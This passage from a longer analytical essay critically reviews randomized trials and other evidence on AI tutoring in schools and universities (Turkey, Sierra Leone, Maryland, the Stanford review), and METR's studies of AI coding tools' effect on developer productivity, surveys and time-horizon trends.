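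Human support achieved more in the Uttar Pradesh trial, where supervisors ran fixed sessions with the software as the main activity. The reading helpers, by contrast, spent 10 minutes of each session on a check-in and several more on reflection, leaving about 15 for the platform. The school also seems to have mattered more than the helper. At one of the two schools in the second district, children without helpers used the platform for 18 minutes a week, compared with three at the other. Only 25 children at the first school took part, and nobody knows what it did differently, but the researchers suggest that local conditions affected how much helpers could achieve. In Tennessee, where sessions were compulsory and daily, pupils practised for 30 minutes a week, less than a quarter of the scheduled time, after cancelled sessions, tests and absences.

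### Judging a product by its heaviest users

When most pupils barely use a product, its maker may be tempted to report on the few who use it more. In a 2024 *Education Next* article, Laurence Holt called this the "5 percent problem", after the small share of pupils who typically use maths software as much as its makers recommend.

Khan Academy's earlier results show how much comparing keen and reluctant users can inflate a claim. THE Journal's *NWEA Study* (2022) reported that eighth graders who used MAP Accelerator, a version of Khan Academy linked to the MAP test, for at least 30 minutes a week scored 2.4 points above the pre-pandemic norm. Those who never used it scored about 2 points below. If scores were as spread out as in the Tennessee trial, the 4.4-point gap would be about 0.23 SD. Eames and colleagues, who tried to remove the differences between keen and reluctant users, projected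 0.085 SD for the same 30 minutes. Most of the gap may therefore have come from differences between the pupils and classes that reached 30 minutes and those that didn't.

In the reading trials, among children without a helper, those who used the platform were already better readers on average and less likely to have special educational needs. Comparing them with non-users would have made the platform look effective even if it had taught them nothing.

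An AI tutor can help the pupils who use it heavily and still barely raise the average across a school system. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026) describes a Utah evaluation of Amira, an AI reading tutor. At-risk pupils who used Amira outperformed similar pupils who did not, but only 249 of 8,036 at-risk pupils, about 3 percent, used it as much as recommended. If those 249 had gained 0.30 SD and the rest nothing, the average gain would have been 0.03 × 0.30, or about 0.01 SD.

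Khan's 0.14 SD is better evidence than these figures because it comes from a lottery, not from a comparison of keen pupils with reluctant ones. His evidence is weaker in a separate note, *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, where he writes that "for students who engaged, Khanmigo did what we designed it to do", meaning that it questioned their reasoning and supported them through a problem. That describes how the tutor behaved but doesn't show whether anyone learned more. It also covers only a minority of students. According to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, only around 15 percent of students with access engage with Khanmigo.

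Researchers have some freedom in deciding who counts as a heavy user. Goblins, an AI maths tutor, reached 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, in 2025–26. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that pupils who solved at least two problems a week, about half of the total, scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who did less. Only 6 percent used it for half an hour a week, the more usual recommendation. The low threshold makes the result relevant to far more pupils, which is an improvement on the Utah figures, but it doesn't account for differences in motivation. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomised trial.

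## AI tutor trials in Turkey, Sierra Leone and a US university

Pupils in Tennessee used Khanmigo too little to show what regular use of an AI tutor does. In an earlier trial in Turkey, pupils used an AI tutor much more. Those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved far more practice problems than pupils without one, but did worse than those pupils in a later exam taken without the chatbot.

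### Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand high school pupils. The pupils had four 90-minute practice sessions over a semester, according to *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026). One group used GPT Base, which worked like the standard ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4, but had guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third group practised without AI. The differences from that third group were:

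| | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | About the same |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. If pupils without AI had averaged 30 out of 100 in both the practice and the exam, pupils with GPT Base would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam. Pupils with GPT Tutor would have averaged about 68 in practice and 30 in the exam.

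Pupils who practised with GPT Tutor scored no better on the exam than those who practised on their own, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The tool had done little or no harm, but a school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both tools worked and that GPT Tutor worked very well. Scores earned with AI help were therefore a poor guide to learning, and would have wrongly ranked GPT Base above practising alone.

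Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch", asking it for solutions they should have worked out themselves. That fits the results, but GPT-4 also made mistakes, and the teachers' guidance may have protected GPT Tutor's users from them. Because the tools differed both in how readily they gave answers and in this protection, the trial cannot show how much of the harm came from easy answers and how much from wrong ones. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which should reduce the harm from wrong answers but also makes copying answers a more reliable way to finish an exercise.

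The pupils who used AI, including the high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Kreijkes and colleagues found something similar in England, where 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Walker and colleagues report that pupils who took notes understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot, yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. Pupils' reports that an AI tutor helps them are therefore weak evidence that it does.

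### Students who learned more with a chatbot

Two American trials from 2026 found that ordinary chatbots can help people learn. Anand and Idan had 179 undergraduates, mostly engineers, study machine learning for three days with either ChatGPT or other resources. Contractor and Reyes asked 211 undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it. In both trials, students who had used AI scored higher on later knowledge tests taken without it, and in the second they were still ahead a week later. Their unaided writing was clearer and more relevant, though no better overall.

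The students may have used AI differently from the pupils in Turkey. An explanation can teach a lot to someone new to a subject, but pupils practising equations need to solve them themselves. Contractor and Reyes found that gains lasted better among students who mainly asked for explanations than among those who had the AI draft their essays. But students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic. The students were also older than the Turkish pupils and used different models for different tasks.

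Making students wait for answers does not always help, either. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students in Germany 25 minutes to prepare for a test. Students with an AI tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than those with only a textbook. Students who could use the tutor from the start scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read alone for the first ten minutes. Cao and colleagues found that 199 American college students learned more from immediate answers with explanations than from a chatbot that began with encouragement and hints. Both results are evidence against a simple rule that a good AI tutor withholds answers, though neither study tested pupils doing weeks of maths homework.

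AI may match a human tutor for some purposes. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. It found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring.

Outside experiments, students are free to use AI to finish their work faster. Rismanchian and colleagues looked for signs of this in 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online maths platform. Their working paper, titled *Faster Completion, Less Learning* according to FutureEd, compared text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on text problems when unsupervised. On supervised tests, their odds of answering text problems correctly fell by about 25 percent relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have got 70 percent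 right would get about 64 percent.

This is a quasi-experiment, and its result depends on the assumption that students' skill at the two kinds of problem would otherwise have followed the same trend. It also has no direct record of students pasting questions into a chatbot. But copying would produce both faster unsupervised work and worse supervised work, and a general decline in maths would have affected graph problems too.

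### Sierra Leone

Google DeepMind reported a much more encouraging result in June 2026. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools. The trial tested Guided Learning, a setting that makes Google's Gemini chatbot ask questions and offer explanations, and mostly avoid giving solutions.

Google ran the trial with several partners, and Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes their roles. Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for disadvantaged learners, led the evaluation. EducAid, a charity that runs schools in Sierra Leone, handled the work there. Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation provided funding. Google therefore had an interest in the outcome, but the researchers registered their analysis plan, and an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote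 and administered the tests. The firm scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

A lottery within each school and grade assigned half of the 48 classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. The other half continued with ordinary lessons. In a Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked with the chatbot on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Teachers prepared questions for pupils to type. All the teachers received the same one-day training, and many taught classes in both groups.

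Pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead, with a 95 percent interval from 0.03 to 0.49. They almost certainly took the final test without AI, because Oxford MeasurEd ran it for both groups and teachers had been told to use Gemini only in the set lessons. That makes the result much better evidence of learning than practice scores would be. Half the questions covered that term's curriculum and half covered broader or earlier material, so the test measured more than familiarity with the same exercises.

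The gain is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Pupils in the Gemini classes started about 0.17 SD behind, and without an adjustment for earlier scores, the estimated gain is 0.22 SD and no longer statistically significant. The adjusted estimate is better, but its confidence interval ranges from a trivial effect to a huge one.

Google and Fab AI translate 0.26 SD into 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. They assume pupils in poorer countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year, so even a moderate effect converts to more than a year of schooling. The comparison classes' average rose by just 0.007 SD between the two tests, with a margin of error of roughly 0.18 SD. Gemini may have looked good partly because the lessons it replaced taught pupils little that the test could detect, as probably also happened with Mindspark in Rajasthan.

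Take-up was unusually high because teachers scheduled the sessions. About 69 percent of pupils used Gemini for at least the 12 hours that Google had requested, and the classes averaged about 15. Google and Fab AI estimate that reaching 12 hours raised scores by 0.38 SD, which is roughly the effect of the offer divided by take-up:

0.258 / 0.69 ≈ 0.37 SD

This estimate assumes that pupils who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing, so it is too high if they did gain. The report's other estimate, 0.016 SD per hour, implies only 0.19 SD for 12 hours, half the claimed effect. That figure assumes every hour is equally useful, which is also doubtful.

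Stronger pupils gained most. The estimates imply that pupils who began one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 SD, while those who began one below gained only about 0.06 SD. Eighth graders gained about 0.35 SD, but seventh graders in the Gemini classes did 0.08 SD worse than the comparison group. Only 16 of the classes were in seventh grade, so a few unusual classes could have produced that result. Even so, a ministry would want to repeat the trial before buying Gemini for seventh graders.

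The trial also tested more than a chatbot. One monitor at each school charged the devices and fixed technical problems, much as the lab supervisors did in Uttar Pradesh. Pupils worked in pairs, and teachers followed a new lesson plan. No classes used that plan with a textbook instead of Gemini, so the trial cannot separate the plan's effect from Gemini's. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's.

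Sharing teachers between the groups made the comparison fairer in one way, because the most gifted teachers could not all end up in the Gemini group. Google and Fab AI argue that any ideas teachers carried over to their other classes would only make Gemini's effect look smaller. But a teacher who spends extra time planning Gemini lessons may have less time for the other class, which would make the effect look larger. In focus groups, some teachers also said that pupils without Gemini had asked to join in, so disappointment could have affected those pupils' work.

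### The University of Maryland

The University of Maryland tested its own AI assistant before deciding whether to offer it to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, by Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and others, reports the results for 2,379 undergraduates in the autumn of 2025. The assistant used GPT-4o and drew its answers from course materials such as slides and readings. To choose which 15 of 30 instructors would add it to their courses, the researchers grouped those who taught the same or similar courses and drew lots within each group.

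Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Recorded participation on the course website, such as quizzes, assignments and discussion posts, was 0.90 SD lower. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, another version of the paper by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports an estimated fall in grades of 0.29 SD across all courses, which is not significant at the 5 percent level. Homework scores were no better with the assistant and possibly worse. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students.

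These would be alarming results if students had relied on the assistant, but only about 15 percent ever opened it. Among those who did, about 40 percent had a single session, according to Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*. If the assistant affected only its users, their grades would have had to fall by:

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

That would take an average student below the first percentile. The same calculation for participation gives a fall of six standard deviations. Neither is believable, so most of the difference must have another cause.

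Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant reduced students' engagement with existing course activities. Students who used it were more likely than classmates who didn't to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. About 74 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. This explanation is plausible for users, but students who never opened the assistant cannot have used it in place of a quiz.

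Adding the assistant could still have affected everyone in a class. Instructors may have offered less help because they expected students to ask the AI. Students also had access to private AI tools throughout, as Palmer (2026) notes in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, and may have taken the official assistant as permission to use ChatGPT for their coursework. If either happened, the loss would be an effect of the university's decision to add the assistant, but not of students learning from it.

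A simpler explanation is that the two groups of instructors differed by chance. If classes were the same size and three of the 15 instructors with the assistant graded one standard deviation more harshly than everyone else, the group's average grade would fall by 0.20 SD. Instructors who set fewer online quizzes would also have less recorded participation, whatever tools their students used. Statistical tests partly account for such differences, but they are less reliable with so few instructors. Bartanen argues that readers could reasonably dismiss the findings because a tool that hardly anyone used should have had no measurable effect. That goes a little too far, because offering the tool might have changed how instructors taught, but the results are weak evidence that AI tutoring harms students.

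Final grades make the result harder to interpret. They often combine exams with homework and participation, so a student could get a lower grade for posting less without knowing less. Instructors who grade on a curve may give similar grades however much a class has learned. Students in either group could also have raised their grades by using ChatGPT on homework, without learning. A common, supervised exam would have avoided most of these problems.

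Even the study's sponsor was cautious. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, told Palmer, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university is still holding off on a wider release.

### What could explain the opposite results

The three trials differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Turkey | Sierra Leone | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
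| Duration | Four 90-minute sessions over a semester | Eight weeks, about 15 hours of use | One semester, with little use |
| Teachers' role | Supplied guidance for GPT Tutor | Planned and led every AI lesson | Made the assistant available |
| Comparison condition | Practice without AI | Ordinary maths lessons | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Outcome | Exam without AI | Outside firm's maths test | Final course grades |
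| Result | −17% with GPT Base, about zero with GPT Tutor | +0.26 SD | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |

The results in Turkey and Sierra Leone probably differ partly because the AI tutors were compared with different things. In Turkey, the comparison was pupils solving maths problems on their own. That is a good way to learn, so even a helpful tutor would struggle to beat it, and a chatbot that solved the problems for pupils could easily make them worse at maths. In Sierra Leone, Gemini replaced lessons from which pupils seem to have learned very little. GPT Tutor might also have done well there, and Guided Learning might have done no better than solitary practice in Turkey.

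Teachers in Sierra Leone also had more control over how pupils used AI. They set the topic and opening questions, and brought the class back together afterwards. About a quarter of pupils' activity with Gemini was aimed at getting a solution in the first week, compared with 5 percent over the whole trial. This is only suggestive evidence that the lesson format kept pupils working, because Google used one of its own models to classify the conversations and pupils may still have been getting used to Gemini in the first week. At Maryland, by contrast, the assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors ended the term with its tutoring mode switched on.

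University students can gain from AI when instructors have a larger role. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that AI tools designed by instructors raised scores by 0.32 SD, with a 95 percent interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The researchers used uncurved scores from tests taken without AI, mostly supervised paper exams, and compared changes from each class's past results. This is stronger evidence about learning than Maryland's grades. But instructors who design a new tool may also rethink the rest of the course, and the estimate would include the benefits of those changes.

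### The Stanford review

So far, few studies of AI in education provide strong causal evidence. Walker and colleagues examined 868 papers from October 2025 to June 2026. Of these, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, and 32 met the review's standard for strong causal evidence. Another 20 papers from an earlier review bring the total to 52. These include the trials in Turkey and Sierra Leone, but the Maryland trial came out too late to be included.

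The reviewers may have missed or wrongly rejected good papers beyond the 52 they included, because they drew mostly on preprints and used an AI model to screen most of the causal studies. Only five of the 28 new papers on tools for students report studies in American schools, and most of the rest cover people beyond school age. Walker and colleagues tentatively conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it produces their work, though neither use has consistent effects.

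One of the school trials isolates the effect of the AI much better than the Khanmigo experiment could. Philip Oreopoulos and others gave 6,997 middle schoolers the same maths software, with or without an AI tutor. Overall, pupils with the tutor did not score significantly higher on a later test. They did better on one of the practised items, but only if the software required three correct answers in a row before they could move on.

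The review also includes tools for teachers, where gains in output are easier to find than gains in learning. In England, ChatGPT cut science teachers' lesson preparation time by 25 minutes a week, or 31 percent, with no detectable loss of quality. At an American university, AI suggestions helped teaching assistants write more and better comments on essays. Students then produced stronger revisions but did not score significantly higher on a later test. When teachers in Turkey received a chatbot to help with their work, their pupils' motivation fell and average exam scores did not change.

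Nobody yet knows whether AI tutoring produces lasting gains. Some American studies found that students were still ahead three to seven days later, but that is too soon to tell whether the gains would last into the next school year. In a longer follow-up, Barcaui tested 85 Brazilian undergraduates 45 days after they had prepared a presentation, and those who had used ChatGPT remembered less. They had spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the others, so they may still have learned as much per hour. A university that wants students to understand the subject would need to know how they used the time they saved.

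### Why published meta-analyses look better

Published meta-analyses of AI in education are much more positive than the Stanford review. These meta-analyses are fatally flawed, according to a new review described in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026). The trials above show several ways that averaging many studies could exaggerate what students learn.

The most obvious mistake is to count assisted performance as learning. In the Turkish trial, GPT Tutor greatly improved practice scores but had roughly no effect on exam scores, so a meta-analysis would reach very different results depending on which scores it used. Suppose six studies test students with AI and find gains of 0.80 SD, and four test them without it and find gains of 0.10 SD. If all ten count equally, the average gain is 0.52 SD, about five times the gain without AI.

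Weak comparison groups can have a similar effect. Meyer and colleagues found in 2024 that German pupils revised their essays more when they got AI feedback than when they got none. In a 2026 trial comparing AI and teacher feedback, they found no significant difference in revisions or later writing. Both comparisons are useful, but a school deciding whether to replace its teachers' comments needs the second. A meta-analysis that included many studies comparing AI feedback with no feedback could make AI look better than teaching when it is only better than no feedback.

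Small studies add to the problem because researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results. With 25 students in each group, a measured effect must be about 0.57 SD or larger to reach statistical significance. If only significant positive results from such trials were published, their average would exceed 0.57 SD even if the true effect were 0.10 SD. Six of the 28 new student studies that passed Stanford's screening had fewer than 60 participants.

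As with the laptop meta-analysis, averaging cannot remove a bias that most of the studies share. Stanford's screening rejected about five in six of the papers with a causal design, so a meta-analysis with looser screening criteria could consist largely of studies that Walker and colleagues would not trust.

The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant differences in effects by measurement tool, length of study or model version. This is only mildly reassuring, because a comparison between groups of small, varied studies can easily miss a large difference. Such a comparison would also miss the reversal in Turkey unless it separated tests that students took with AI from tests they took without it.

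## METR's trials of AI coding tools with experienced developers

Trials of AI at work usually measure how well people perform while using it, because employers mainly need the work done. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, began two such trials with programmers in 2025. In the first, AI slowed the programmers down, though they believed it was speeding them up. In the second, so many programmers were unwilling to work without AI that METR did not trust the results.

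### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers worked on large projects they knew well. On average, a project had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developer had contributed to it for five years.

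Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. This gave 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging about two hours each. Because every developer did tasks under both conditions, a few unusually fast people could not distort the comparison much, which matters in a trial of only 16 developers. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

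The researchers fixed the list of tasks before the coin flip, so the AI could not change what they counted. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or the number of changes that programmers submitted, and AI can increase both without producing more useful work. In this trial, developers with AI wrote 47 percent more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, which a line count would have recorded as a gain. Becker and colleagues instead measured time, including time spent on corrections that a reviewer asked for, so their measure is close to finished output.

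Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

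For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they had needed about 80 minutes with it, but they had needed about 119. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed. This is an easy mistake because nobody does the same task both with and without AI and compares the times.

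In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it, checking its work and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

The lower end of the interval, a 2 percent slowdown, is close to no effect, so the trial is much stronger evidence against the 20 to 40 percent savings that people expected than for a slowdown of any particular size. Developers timed themselves and knew when they were using AI. But since they thought it was helping, careless timing would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one. Unlike in Tennessee, low take-up cannot explain the result, because developers used AI in about 84 percent of the recorded tasks where they were allowed to.

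Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on large and complicated code. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. The AI also lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have. The trial was too small to test these explanations properly, and the researchers call this part of their analysis speculative.

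METR's researchers also warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a great deal. In an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers with AI built a very simple web server 56 percent faster than those without it. An expert working on familiar code is a much tougher comparison, much as Gyan Shala's lessons were for the maths software in Gujarat.

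### The follow-up

By August 2025, when METR began its second trial, more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a programming task with little supervision. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial and 47 were new, some of them from smaller and younger projects. Pay fell from $150 an hour to $50, but the design was otherwise much the same.

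| | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI saved time. The evidence that something changed between the two trials is stronger. A rough calculation that treats them as separate samples suggests that chance alone would produce a swing from +19 to −18 percent less than one time in 20. But six of the original developers did not take part in the second trial, and the lower pay may have affected who did.

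METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases that view on conversations with participants and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### Why METR did not trust the new data

METR's main worry was that developers increasingly refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One of the original 16 wanted to help with the research but was reluctant to give up the tools, explaining, "I really like using AI!" Developers who refuse for that reason probably expect the most from AI. If they are right about their own work, the trial missed the developers who gain most, and its estimate of the time saved is too low.

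Developers who did take part could still keep tasks out of the lottery. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. This probably makes the estimate too low as well, possibly by a lot. Suppose that AI saves 4 percent of the time on the tasks developers submit and 50 percent on the quarter of their tasks that they hold back. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the true saving is:

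0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 50% = 15.5%

The trial would report 4 percent.

The pay cut from $150 to $50 probably pushed the estimate in the same direction, since developers got less compensation for giving up a tool they like. It may also have discouraged busy or highly paid developers, whose gains from AI could be larger or smaller than average. METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more than the pay.

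Refusals and missing tasks narrow what the trial covers, but the coin flip still allows a fair comparison among the tasks that developers submit. After the coin flip, however, some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers mostly abandon the longest of these tasks, working without AI looks quicker than it is, and the estimated time saving is again too low.

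Agents also made time hard to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. If an agent runs for an hour and the developer spends 15 minutes instructing it and checking its work, recording the full hour hides most of the time saved, but recording 15 minutes leaves out any time lost in switching between tasks. The records could therefore understate or overstate the time saved, depending on what developers wrote down.

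Changes in the work itself are just as hard to interpret. Some developers said that using AI changed the quality of their finished code or how much documentation and how many tests they wrote. The time saved understates AI's benefit if the work done with it was better, and overstates the benefit if the work was worse. Other developers had started choosing tasks that suited AI, and a large time saving on a task that was hardly worth doing makes AI look more valuable than it is.

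METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. One objection is that the first trial found developers' expectations of AI to be badly wrong, so those who refuse to work without it may not be the ones who gain most. TFD (2026) checked this with METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI cut task time by 6 percent overall, by 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5 percent on the rest. This suggests that developers could partly predict where AI would save more time. However, TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no margins of error.

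TFD also filled in the missing data by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those in the sample that gained most. This raised the estimated time saving to about 20 percent. TFD presents this only as a rough illustration that leans high, but the true saving could be higher still. For example, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without is a 90 percent saving, far above any estimate in TFD based on the sample.

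### Other ways to measure the effect

METR listed six alternatives, and each one solves some of these problems at the cost of others:

| Design | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | More developers would agree to work without AI | Higher cost, and only a brief sample of their work |
| A fixed task for everyone, with or without AI | Developers cannot hold back tasks | The task may not resemble their usual work |
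| A lottery between developers instead of tasks | Developers have less reason to choose tasks strategically | More may refuse, and the estimate is less precise |
| Records of ordinary AI use | Large amounts of realistic data | No fair estimate of what would have happened without AI |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can cover a person's whole job | Answers depend on people's guesses |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | Easy to repeat, with nobody giving up AI | No measure of how much people gain from the agents |

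Randomly choosing which developers always have AI and which never do gives less precise results than the original design, because programmers differ so much in speed. The original design compares each developer's tasks with AI to the same person's tasks without it, so those differences largely cancel out.

In November 2026 METR tried a version of the fixed task in which nobody had to give up AI, which removed the main reason for refusing to take part. In this pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the results that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. But the pilot measured only the gain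 from one model to the next on a single task, so it cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew instead on the company's internal data and staff interviews. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. No trial of individual programmers could measure progress across a whole company. But the estimate compares one period with another, as the Maine laptop evaluation did, so crediting AI with the difference requires a further judgement. Outsiders cannot check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted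 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The May 2026 survey

Questionnaires don't require anyone to work without AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

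Speed can rise much more than value because people take on work that AI makes cheap. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works at the usual speed for the rest of the week. Measured by how long the same work would have taken without AI, the researcher's speed is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times the usual

If the website hardly matters, the week's work is worth about the same as before. METR thinks value is the better measure, though it is harder to judge.

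Respondents also estimated, looking back, that the gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025. That is close to what the developers in the first trial believed that spring, when they estimated that AI cut their time by 20 percent, which would make them 1.25 times as fast. Their measured speed with AI was about 0.84 times normal (1/1.19). The survey covered different people and asked about value, so its respondents may have been right about their own work. But if their answers for 2026 are too high by the same proportion as the developers' estimates were, a reported gain of 2 times would be about 1.3 times. Nobody knows whether that proportion has stayed the same. According to METR, the first trial is the only study that has compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure.

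There are other signs of exaggeration. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial and adjusted for it. They may also have adjusted too far, or do work that AI helps with less. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. Office workers' reports of time savings also depend on people guessing their own gains.

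### How the first result aged

The 19 percent slowdown describes tools that programmers used in the spring of 2025. METR tracks progress since then by time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

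The rate of improvement is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a plausible systematic error in the estimates of how long people need for the tasks would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

A horizon of 27 hours does not mean that an agent saves an expert 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises thinking of task lengths as the time a new hire or freelancer would need, but the developers in the first trial had years of experience with their code. Real work is also messier than a benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that, at an 80 percent success rate, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long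 as OpenAI's own figure for work inside the company. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful.

Even so, the 2025 result is a poor basis for predicting what current tools will do. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a trial that takes a year to run and publish describes tools far behind those on sale when it appears. Results from a laptop program that take ten years to arrive, as Peru's did, can still be informative about the next batch of laptops, but a company choosing coding tools needs newer evidence, ideally with the model and the dates stated next to every figure.

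The finding that developers misjudged their own speed should hold longer than the 19 percent slowdown. The misjudgment depends less on the model than on the difficulty of estimating how long the same task would have taken with or without AI, and better tools do not remove that difficulty. The size and even the direction of the error may have changed, since people who once expected too much of AI could now expect too little. But developers' confidence that AI saves them time was not good evidence in 2025, and showing that it is now would require a new comparison with measured times.

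## Customer support and software firms: from faster tasks to finished output

METR's trials timed single programming tasks, but a company that pays for AI usually wants more finished output, meaning work that is complete and in use. A draft reply or a block of new code is only intermediate output, because somebody still has to check it, correct it or combine it with other work. There is good evidence that AI has raised finished output in customer support. Software firms have so far produced much more code with AI, but without a measurable increase in finished software.

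### A support assistant

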